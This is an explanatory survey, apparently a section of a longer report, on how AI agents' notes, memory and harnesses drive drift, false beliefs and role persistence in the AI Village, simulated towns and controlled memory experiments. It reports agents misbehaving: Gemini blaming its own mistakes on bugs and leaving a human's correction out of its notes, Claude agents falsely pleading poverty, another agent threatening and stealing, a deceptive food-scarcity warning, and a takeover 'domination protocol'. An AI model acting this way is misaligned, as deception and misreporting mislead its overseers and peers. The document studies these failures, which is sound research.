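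Google's Gemma and Gemini models produced far more distressed language than the others. The largest Gemma model scored 5 or more in over 70% of the eight-turn conversations, while every model outside these two families did so in less than 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised for its "frankly astounding inability" to solve a puzzle. The researchers traced Gemma's tendency to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They could not make the same comparison for Gemini, because its versions from before that training are not public. Further training Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut the share of its responses with high scores from 35% to 0.3%.

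These results make it likely that training contributed to the despairing tone of Gemini's plea. They do not explain why it blamed its computer, since the distressed models in the experiment mostly blamed themselves. Distress also built up within those conversations, with the largest Gemma model's average score rising from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Clearing the context would normally end such a build-up, but an agent's notes can carry a record of its failures into the next session. Both explanations can therefore hold, as training may incline Gemini to misread errors and its notes may then preserve the misreading.

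The Village provides some evidence for each explanation. Gemini 3 Pro kept separate notes but also reported its mistakes as bugs. When Binksmith corrected it, it asked for a human volunteer to reproduce them. The evidence indicated that the errors were its own, and it recorded in its notes that it had debunked the bugs itself, without mentioning Binksmith. This suggests a tendency common to Gemini models, though Gemini 3 Pro may have picked up the habit from Gemini 2.5 Pro in the chat. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour supports the explanation based on its notes, since it stopped fighting its adversary after it recorded the correction, even though the model was the same.

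Kozobarich and Horwitz noticed that Gemini's displayed reasoning had begun to describe many problems as simple misclicks, while Gemini's chat messages and notes still described them as bugs. They suspect that a smaller model rewrites the reasoning before anyone sees it, so it is unclear whether Gemini itself had recognised its mistakes.

The organisers could help separate the two explanations by running fresh copies of Gemini with blank notes, especially if they gave half of them a more accurate clicking tool. If the copies that rarely misclicked also came to believe in sabotage, the model's disposition would be the better explanation. If the belief appeared mainly in copies that had recorded many early failures, that would suggest the notes were responsible. The organisers could also give a Claude model Gemini's notes from early June 2026. If it started looking for the adversary too, the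 notes alone would be enough to pass on the belief, but they would not be enough if it ran `curl` and deleted the entry.

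## Simulated towns and what their agents write down

In some simulated towns, agents die if they fail to find food or earn money, whereas an agent in the AI Village keeps its computer and its place in the group however badly it performs. Researchers can also rerun a whole simulated community with one part changed, such as the goal or the agents' access to old notes. The Village's organisers have seldom done this. Since *Generative Agents*, which simulated a town of 25 characters, three projects have tested whether agents take up lasting roles or build on what other agents wrote.

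### Project Sid: choosing an occupation

In 2024, the company Altera ran societies of agents in Minecraft, the largest with more than 1,000 members. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a smaller experiment on occupations, in which 30 agents shared a village for 20 minutes. The researchers gave every agent the same personality and the same goal, to survive together and create an efficient community. They also gave each agent ready-made memories of where to find the farmland, the forest, the pasture, the mine and the town hall.

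From then on, the harness stored each agent's conversations, actions and observations, and kept summaries of what the other agents were doing. Every five to ten seconds, the model used these summaries, the common goal and the agent's current subgoal to decide what to work on. After the run, GPT-4o inferred occupations from the subgoals, five at a time. These included farmer, miner, guard, engineer and blacksmith, and most agents kept one occupation for much of the run. The agents' actions fit their occupations. Farmers gathered seeds, guards made fences and artists picked flowers.

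When the researchers then removed the part of the harness that made agents aware of each other, the agents' occupations became much more alike and no longer lasted. The researchers never removed the common goal, which people had written, but changing it strongly influenced which occupations appeared. When the goal was a military society, some agents became scouts and strategists, and when it was an artistic village, some became curators and collectors.

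The published prompt also helps to explain why an occupation lasted. It showed the agent its current subgoal and instructed it:

- "Keep the same subgoal unless you don't have one or it's already been accomplished."

A task like ensuring a stable food supply never ends, so a farmer that obeyed this instruction would farm until the run ended. One agent gave the same sentence about automated farming as its subgoal five times in a row. GPT-4o classified this as an engineer's work, though the researchers acknowledge that "farmer" would also have fit.

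The instruction may not fully explain why agents kept their occupations, because occupations did not last among agents that were unaware of each other. If those agents received the same instruction, they needed something more to keep an occupation, perhaps the knowledge that others were already doing the remaining jobs. But Ahn and colleagues do not specify how the prompt changed when they removed the summaries.

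In a second experiment, the agents' tax payments depended more on the current text of their constitution than on the opinions they had picked up. The constitution required 25 citizens to put 20% of their possessions in a community chest at regular intervals. Three other agents campaigned for higher or lower taxes, and halfway through the 20-minute run the citizens voted on amendments. In one run, the amended constitution lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. When the researchers kept the old constitution in force, payments stayed the same, even though the three agents had campaigned there too.

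The project's best-known result, the spread of a religion, is weaker evidence of whether a belief lasts. The researchers instructed 20 of 500 agents to convert the others to the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody religion. They counted any agent that mentioned "pasta" or "spaghetti" as at least an indirect convert. The number of converts rose for more than two hours, but it could not have fallen because agents never lost this status.

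### TerraLingua: writing for successors

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, gave agents short lives so that knowledge could outlast an agent only if it passed to others. In Project Sid, no agent had to take over from a dead one. Each TerraLingua run started with 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. They had to find food to keep up their energy, and died after at most 100 steps. An agent with enough energy could create a new one, which inherited a slightly altered version of its personality. A run could last 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifetimes.

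An agent's private memory was a short note that it wrote at each step and saw at the next. The prompt asked it to keep the note to about 150 tokens. To store something for longer, it could create an "artifact", a text of up to 500 tokens that it left on a square for as long as it chose, even forever. Any agent that reached the square could read the text, change it, carry it off or destroy it. All the agents ran on a fairly small open model from DeepSeek.

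In the standard version, the prompt explained the rules of the world and gave the agents little guidance beyond trying to understand it. The researchers then changed the prompt, the food supply or the agents' access to information, and ran each version five times. These are some of the averages:

| Version | Length of run (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Prompt contains only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
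| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents cannot see existing artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps and food is plentiful | 419 | 3.7 |

Agents whose prompt encouraged creativity wrote almost twice as much as those in the standard version, but they rarely looked for food or reproduced. Their populations died out after little more than one lifetime, so hardly any agents were left to read the many records. The AI Village's agents do survive, but they seldom open their archives.

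In the standard version, agents built on earlier texts. The researchers had a Claude model trace which artifacts drew on which, and the longest chain in each run averaged 175 links across runs. One chain began with notes about first meetings and proposals to cooperate. Later agents turned these into rules for sharing energy, then into a master plan that included other agents' maps of food. Another agent left markers to find its own way around, and others later used them to reach food.

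A political dispute also continued across generations through artifacts. Near the end of one run, an agent wrote a "domination protocol" for taking over the grid, and four steps later an artifact appeared with orders for everyone to report to a command hub. About a hundred steps after that, a "freedom manifesto" described such orders as outdated. Another command appeared at step 2,790, which was 191 steps after the protocol. No agent lived longer than 100 steps, so none could have taken part in the whole dispute.

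Most artifacts were much less influential. On average, 41% of the agents in the author's community read an artifact, compared with 6% of those outside it. The design accounts for part of this gap, because agents had to go to a square to read its text, and the researchers identified communities by who had met, talked or exchanged things. Most artifacts also repeated earlier ones with small changes. In the standard version, the Claude model rated about one in 250 as moderately or highly novel.

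When the researchers hid existing artifacts, chains of borrowing stayed short, as one would expect. Surprisingly, these populations also survived longest. *TerraLingua* attributes this to the model having less text to process at each step. Having more text to process could also explain why populations whose agents saw their last 20 steps lasted less than half as long as the standard ones. In Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini also did worse when it could see more of its history. Shared records therefore had a drawback as well as a benefit, at least for a small model, although with only five runs per version, chance may have had a large effect on the results.

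Successors could also inherit falsehoods. One agent posted a warning that food was scarce in the south, after writing in its private reasoning that it wanted to keep others away and have the area to itself. Another artifact was described in its own text as an "Energy Sharing Hub" that readers should activate to transfer ten units of energy, but artifacts in this world are only text and cannot transfer anything. The Claude model gave the hub 4 out of 5 for novelty, so a high novelty score did not mean that an artifact was useful or even true.

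### Emergence AI's towns and a Californian village

In TerraLingua, every agent ran on the same model. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compared different models by giving them the same town to run. The authors' company, Emergence AI, set up five towns of ten agents each for 15 days, with identical characters, jobs, rules and starting resources. Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

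These agents had far more memory than those in TerraLingua. The harness logged events automatically, and an agent could search the log. It could also write a diary, store long-term memories and label its relationships with others, for example as rivals or best friends. A separate section, called the "soul", held its deepest convictions, which were supposed to override everything else in its context. Each turn's prompt included the agent's stored memories, relationships and soul, along with summaries of its past.

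The same prompt gave the agent a job description that ended with a "north star", such as building a community with a living culture, and a general aim to explore, thrive and find fulfilment. The agents had to earn credits to restore their energy, and they died if their energy ran out. They earned credits mainly by presenting their achievements and winning each other's votes.

| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Articles added to the constitution | What happened |
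|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | No crimes; 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Crimes increased throughout |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | Crimes rose quickly, then levelled off |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Few crimes and no votes; activity stopped after about a week |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | Frequent violence; everyone died within four days |

Grok's agents committed 180 crimes before they died out, according to *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026). Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same general outcome, but published detailed figures for only one run of each. They also chose cheap models, so the results are not a ranking of the companies' best ones.

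Claude's town behaved less well than the table suggests. Its agents cast 98% of their votes in favour, which counts as rubber-stamping on the researchers' scale. They also begged for credits by claiming to have none. The researchers checked these messages against the town's accounts and confirmed 18 as false, more than in any other town. The prompt showed each agent its balance at every turn, so the agents probably hadn't forgotten it.

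In the mixed town, the survivors spent several days preparing for a newcomer that never arrived. They had proposed a new agent called Lux, and the town hall's records marked the proposal as implemented, but the harness never created the agent. The survivors adopted a welcome protocol, registered a tool named after Lux, and published a letter in which they told Lux that its arrival changed everything. The episode resembles the AI Village's search for 93 contacts, except that an official record supported the mistake. The agents could still have noticed, because every prompt listed the town's residents and Lux was not among them.

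The same town also has the clearest case of agents building on each other's work. On day 12, an agent called Lovely, running on Claude, published an analysis of 2,110 logged actions. It cited four earlier papers from the town, one of them by Kade, the other Claude agent, and made four predictions to check later. Lovely also built a brick monument to the agents that had died. Akkil and colleagues call the papers a "self-organized" research programme. The agents did choose the subject and use earlier papers, but their general purpose came from their prompts. Lovely's assigned job was to be the city's memory and preserve shared history, and Kade's was to bet on predictions and publish the results.

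On day 10, Kade threatened Flora, an agent running on Gemini that kept setting fire to buildings, and stole its credits twice. Kade's threat listed the fires, including two at its own home and two at the library, so it had kept track of them. The threat and thefts were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions. In the all-Claude town, the agent with the same name and job committed none.

In June 2026, agents also wrote rules for a community of real people at Edge Esmeralda, a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, announced for 30 May to 27 June (Edge Esmeralda, 2026). The organisers' account, Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*, counts 239 personal agents, each with its own lasting memory. On a forum that a resident built, agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a "living constitution". The account does not record how many agents took part, or whether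 any of them remembered the constitution and followed it later. Some residents asked a chatbot they already used to write down what it knew about them, then edited the text and gave it to their village agent. One resident complained that the agent had invented details about them. Each agent worked for a particular person, so any purpose it kept up for four weeks came mostly from its owner.

### How much the prompts decided

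The main objection to simulated societies is that a model may have already learned from its training data how such societies develop. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that models can infer what a scenario is about and draw on what they learned about it, even when researchers remove identifying details from the prompt. The towns made this easy because a model placed in a village with farmland and a mine has been trained on text about farmers and miners, and one that can amend a constitution has been trained on text about parliaments. Ahn and colleagues concede that agents trained on human knowledge cannot show how a society would invent democracy or money from nothing.

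The prompts often asked for the behaviour that the researchers then observed. Emergence AI told its "conflict mediator" to "manufacture productive conflict", including by physical confrontation, and told its intelligence specialist, "Take what you can". The prompt listed punching and intimidation as ways to regain influence, although it also called physical violence criminal. The first fight in Grok's town was between the agents with these two jobs.

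Flora's job in each town was to manage resources, and it was told in its prompt that the economy should punish inaction. In Claude's town, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" on the first day, and the others passed it. In Grok's town, Flora complained about tax evaders and, within minutes, stole another agent's credits. In the mixed town, it became an arsonist. Since all three had the same job description, neither the prompt nor a correct guess about the experiment can fully explain the differences, and the rest must come from the model, the other agents and chance.

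Grok's agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in their own town. This suggests that an agent's companions affect its behavior, but the agents' jobs could also explain the difference, because only three of the ten characters in the mixed town ran on Grok and the conflict mediator was not one of them. Emergence AI also did not test any town without diaries or stored memories. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) points out that open-ended simulations involve more design choices, including how memory works, so there are more places where a small change could alter the outcome.

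Emergence AI's towns provide only weak evidence about whether agents keep their roles over time, because every agent read its job description at every turn and nobody tested whether it would keep the job without that reminder. The GPT-5-mini agents had the same reminders but never cast a vote, so the reminders were not enough to keep them working towards their purpose.

One of Project Sid's results is better supported. Agents with and without awareness of each other had the same village, the same common goal and the same knowledge from the model of what villagers do, but only those that could see what others were doing divided up the work. This supports the claim that agents specialise in response to each other. It does not show that an agent would remain a farmer for long, because the run lasted 20 minutes and agents were prompted to keep their subgoals.

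TerraLingua offers better evidence that a role can outlast the agent that first defined it, since the researchers assigned no occupations and agents died throughout the run. In the standard world, agents wrote guides to who should do what, and others revised them. One guide sent agents with high "openness" to explore and put the conscientious ones in charge of planning routes. The agents invented these jobs, but the harness had given each agent its personality traits and showed them to it at every step. When the researchers hid the artifacts from the agents, they found less division of labour than in any other version. A model that guessed it was in an experiment on culture might write a constitution in any version, but it could not build on a text it could not see.

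## Experiments that test what notes do

In the public runs, developers often changed the model, the harness and the notes together. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary one of them and keep the rest fixed. They are much shorter than the public runs, and many use small or cheap models.

### A harness that revises itself

During the live Gemini runs, people watched the stream and repaired the harness by hand. In *Continual Harness* (May 2026), Karten and colleagues gave this job to a second copy of the playing model, which they call the Refiner.

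The agent begins Pokémon Red or Emerald with the basic harness of screenshots and a local text map that took Gemini 3 Pro through three gyms. After a warm-up period, the Refiner reads the latest stretch of play at regular intervals. It looks for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls, stalled objectives and unexplored places. It then edits the harness in four passes:

1. It rewrites the prompt to address the failures it found.
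2. It creates, changes or deletes helpers.
3. It turns successful sequences of actions into tools, and repairs tools whose code has crashed.
4. It adds missing notes, updates outdated ones and lowers the priority of notes about places the agent has left.

The game then continues from the same point with the edited harness. The agent can also make these edits itself. Many earlier methods restart the task after each revision, so they never reach problems that appear only late in a game.

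Karten and colleagues compared this with the basic harness alone and with an expert-built harness that included a route planner and a list of objectives. They also tested two versions in which the agent inherited the notes, tools and helpers from a successful earlier run, one with the Refiner still revising them and one with it switched off. They ran each combination at least three times and reported the median.

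The table shows how many of the milestones in Emerald each Gemini 3 model reached in 24 hours, and what the run cost:

| Model | Basic harness | Self-revising harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, with inherited notes and tools |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13%, for a similar or higher cost |

Pro could already reach nearly all the milestones, so self-revision mainly lowered its cost. For Flash, the table gives the self-revising version that did slightly better than the basic harness; results from the other two varied more from run to run. Flash-Lite did worse with every self-revising version than with the basic harness. Karten and colleagues conclude that a model has to be capable enough to use what the harness provides. Flash-Lite may also have written poor revisions, since the Refiner uses the same model as the player.

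The self-revising harness closed more than half the gap between the basic and expert harnesses, measured in button presses. The rest of the gap was mostly in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in long battles.

### How much the notes contributed

Each agent saw the titles of all its stored notes in every prompt but had to request a note to read its text. Karten and colleagues examined how agents used their notes at one difficult place in each game, a gym in Emerald and Mt. Moon in Red. Agents that started from scratch wrote many notes and rarely went back to them. Agents with inherited notes actively consulted them, though most entries still went unused.

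These findings come from a single run for each condition, which the researchers chose as representative. They counted a note as used if the agent opened or cited it, so they would have missed cases where the agent learned what it needed from its title. Inherited notes might also be more useful simply because they can cover places the agent hasn't reached yet. An agent entering Mt. Moon for the first time has no notes of its own about the cave, but an earlier run may have left it a description of the way out.

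Karten and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over the basic harness to tools, especially route planners. At first, the planners' routes were nearly 50% longer than the best possible ones. The excess soon fell below 10%, and agents called the planners hundreds of times in a day. Many other tools went unused, but the Refiner repaired the ones the agent relied on. A broken route planner is easier to notice than a false note, because the character visibly fails to arrive. The researchers inferred the tools' contribution from the agents' routes and tool calls. They did not report runs with the tools but without notes, which would have measured it more directly.

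An agent can also inherit good components and stop using them. In the Red runs where revision continued, agents made few calls to helpers, and on average only about 6% of those calls went to inherited ones. The new helpers had not gone through the same repairs. According to an appendix, these runs fell behind the agents that had started from scratch, and then behind the basic harness. But the main text describes the same runs as more efficient than starting from scratch at every milestone. These accounts conflict, so it is unclear whether the runs fell behind, but it is well documented across three runs that agents rarely used the inherited helpers.

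### Changing a single entry

Other researchers have measured what one note does by replacing it and leaving everything else alone. In 150 test cases, *StateWise* (2026) gave agents the same task with a correct record, a corrupted version of that record, or no record. The corrupted record made agents fail more often and take unsafe actions. Deleting it reduced the harm, but the agents then lacked information they needed to finish. An overseer who finds a false entry should therefore replace it with a true one where possible.

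*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports an even larger effect on answers to questions. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Such a large effect is unsurprising, because the questions depended on that memory.

The same study also tracked memories as models repeatedly rewrote them. On two measures of distortion, rates rose from between 7% and 16% when the models first extracted the memories from a conversation to between 70% and 93% by the fourth round. In one example, a woman's plan to build an academy became a statement that she was already building it, just as the invented agent at the manor house lost the word "probably".

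False entries can also produce more false entries. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent read from its own store of records and added to it, with no attacker involved. After the first step, the agent wrote every false record itself, in good faith, based on what it had read. False records eventually made up 99% of the store. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a similar cycle for general rules, in which a faulty rule shapes what an agent does and the agent then derives the rule again from the results. Deleting the original rule may not be enough if the agent has already written others based on it. The paper proposes keeping the records of what happened, deriving rules from them for each task and discarding the rules afterwards.

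Correcting a claim in conversation does little if the agent has already saved it in its notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal agents that had saved claims from a user. Without a correction, one agent failed in 36% of later tests. The rate was 34% when the user took the claim back in conversation and 30% when the user told the agent to edit its notes. A second agent program gave similar results. About three quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes after the editing, which may be why the improvement was modest.

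### State drift: acting on the outdated fact

Sometimes an agent has the right information and still acts on an old version. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "state drift". Suppose an agent works out that a project with 1,600 annotators needs five more from outside. If the first number changes, the agent has to update the second too, even if nobody mentions the second number.

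The researchers first used an existing test about long conversations and gave the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the passages it needed. It failed 36 of 306 questions. Two other models reviewed the failures, and both classified the same 16 as state drift. That count is probably too high, since two human annotators labelled fewer cases as drift. In most of the other failures, the model answered when it should have abstained, or gave a correct answer in the wrong form.

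Fan and colleagues then built a harder test with 322 questions about 234 invented scenarios. A program tracked each value as it changed, and a language model turned the changes into dialogue. The researchers therefore knew the correct answer to each question and the wrong answer an agent would give if, for example, it missed an update. Even the long scenarios had no more than about 15,000 tokens, so the models could see a whole scenario at once.

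With the whole conversation in its context, DeepSeek answered 15% of the questions correctly. In 64% of cases, it gave the wrong answer that the scenario was designed to elicit. The best model given the full conversation, GPT-5.4 Nano, scored 28%. Because these models had the full conversation in context, their mistakes cannot have come from cleared text or a failed search. The scenarios were deliberate traps and the models were cheap ones, so these figures don't measure how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work.

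The researchers had more success when they told the model to list the history of each relevant value, in order and with turn numbers, before answering. The model then had to follow rules such as preferring later values and recalculating anything that depended on them. On 60 questions, this raised the scores of six memory systems by 32 to 67 percentage points. Part of the gain came from seeing the transcript again and writing more before answering. Compared with general note-taking of the same length with the same transcript, the ordered history and its rules still added 15 to 32 points.

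The method was built to counter the traps in the test, so it has an advantage there. On the older test, it added 12 to 25 points over general note-taking for the weaker of two models, but made little difference for the stronger one. Still, the results support dated notes like those Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a wall in Pokémon.

### Tool drift: a few memories that spread too far

A true note can still do harm if the agent applies it in the wrong place. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues tested this in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (May 2026), using memories of users' private habits. In one scenario, the memories described a user who liked to skim novels. When the agent then had to merge a large product catalogue, it chose "quick" checks instead of "comprehensive" ones.

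The researchers wrote 105 scenarios in seven professional fields, including healthcare and finance. Each had five or six biased memories, which reflected a tendency such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk. They ran every scenario with these memories, with neutral ones and with none, and counted how many important settings were worse than in the run without memories. Across eight models, biased memories made 38% to 83% of the settings worse, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The effect nearly reached its maximum even when only a small share of the memories was biased.

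Shared words explain part of this, since a memory about a "quick" read may draw attention to a setting called "quick". But when the researchers gave each task biased memories written for a different task, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. In an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, the memories shifted internal activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to favour speed or low cost. Shifting the activity the opposite way restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

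Storing the memories in commercial-style memory software did not make them safer. The software often removed the personal context, so the agent received a habit from someone's private life as a general instruction. Prompting GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%. A separate filter removed all the biased memories, but in a harder test it also removed 39% of the relevant ones.

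These are worst cases because the researchers kept rewriting the scenarios to increase their effect on GPT-5.2. Only 15 of the 105 remained in their original form. The memories also described a user, whereas the notes in the public runs mostly described the agent's own work.

### Controlled tests of goal drift

The first careful test of goal drift used a simulated investment fund. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave an agent a goal in its system prompt, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received emails and news articles containing arguments for the opposite goal, but no orders to change. The researchers ran each setting 20 times and measured how much less the agent invested in line with its goal than in a run without this pressure, on a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (complete drift).

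When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93. They drifted far less when the prompt added that profit was their only goal and that they should ignore emissions. So other messages can override a goal even when the agent sees it at every step, and the goal's wording matters a great deal.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit before returning to its main goal of reducing emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. They were especially bad at selling stocks they had already bought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

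Arike and colleagues ran two further tests to find the cause. When they replaced the first phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the main problem. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, the agents increasingly failed to return to useful work. They conclude that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier actions, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

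Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. These models all kept to their goal for 30 steps under the same kind of pressure, with a more explicit prompt. The researchers then gave them the history of a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted and had them continue it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when allowed to reason before acting, usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

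Menon and colleagues also tested whether an agent would drop its goal when told to. After 15 steps, they changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions, without drawing attention to the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extra reasoning kept pursuing profit, but Claude was much better at switching with extra reasoning. In a second simulated setting, an emergency room, most models recovered from an inherited history, so the effect depends on the task, though that test used only five runs per condition.

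In both studies, the goal stayed in the prompt and the agent could see its earlier actions. An agent that works from summaries can also lose the conditions attached to its goal. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 project rules in a conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, and had a model summarise it repeatedly. On average over five runs, 91% of the rules were intact after one summary, 62% after two and 46% after three. The model went back to its defaults without any sign that rules were missing.

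Summaries can also keep an agent working after it should have stopped. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) sampled 24 next actions from the same moment in a task, giving the agent either a summary or its full history. With the summary, the agent was more likely to continue when no further action was needed. An agent that resumes work after consolidating its notes may therefore look persistent only because it hasn't noticed that the task is finished.

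### Projections from a simulation

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much larger effects. In 847 simulated workflows, drift cut the success rate from 87.3% to 50.6% and roughly tripled the need for human help. Rath set the correct answers and the agents' behaviour through the simulation's parameters, so these figures are projections of how agents might behave, not measurements of decline in running systems.

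The comparison is also partly circular. Rath classified a workflow as drifting when it had a low stability score. The frequency of human intervention was one of the 12 measures in that score, so workflows with more interventions were more likely to be classified as drifting. The same applies to disagreements between agents, which also counted toward the score. Rath's proposed remedies, which together reduced drift by 81.5%, were also tested only in simulation. The paper lists things to monitor but gives no evidence of how quickly real agents deteriorate.

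### Which explanations the tests support

The experiments with single entries are strong evidence that a false note alone can misdirect an agent. This makes context poisoning a credible explanation for much of the time Gemini spent looking for the Tea. It also fits Gemini 2.5 Pro's growing record of attacks in the AI Village, since agents can build new false entries on old ones. But the experiments don't show where the first mistake came from in either case.

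Fan and colleagues' results help explain why Claude Opus 4.1 advertised Heifer's support even though its notes also recorded the charity's rejection. More notes or a better search would not have solved that problem.

A long history seemed to hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon and GPT-4o mini in Vending-Bench, and the tests of goal drift support the explanation that agents copy what they have been doing. If so, clearing the history may help an agent try something else, as it may have helped Claude Opus 4.5 at Erika's gym. The goal-drift results may not apply to an agent that reads only a short summary of its past, because notes carried over little of the tendency to cheat in Vaid's experiment.

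*Continual Harness* supports the view that Gemini owed much of its progress to its tools, and it is consistent with the improvement in Anthropic's shop after software took over the accounts. It also shows that the same harness can help one model and harm another, so the notes alone are unlikely to explain why newer models did better in the public runs.
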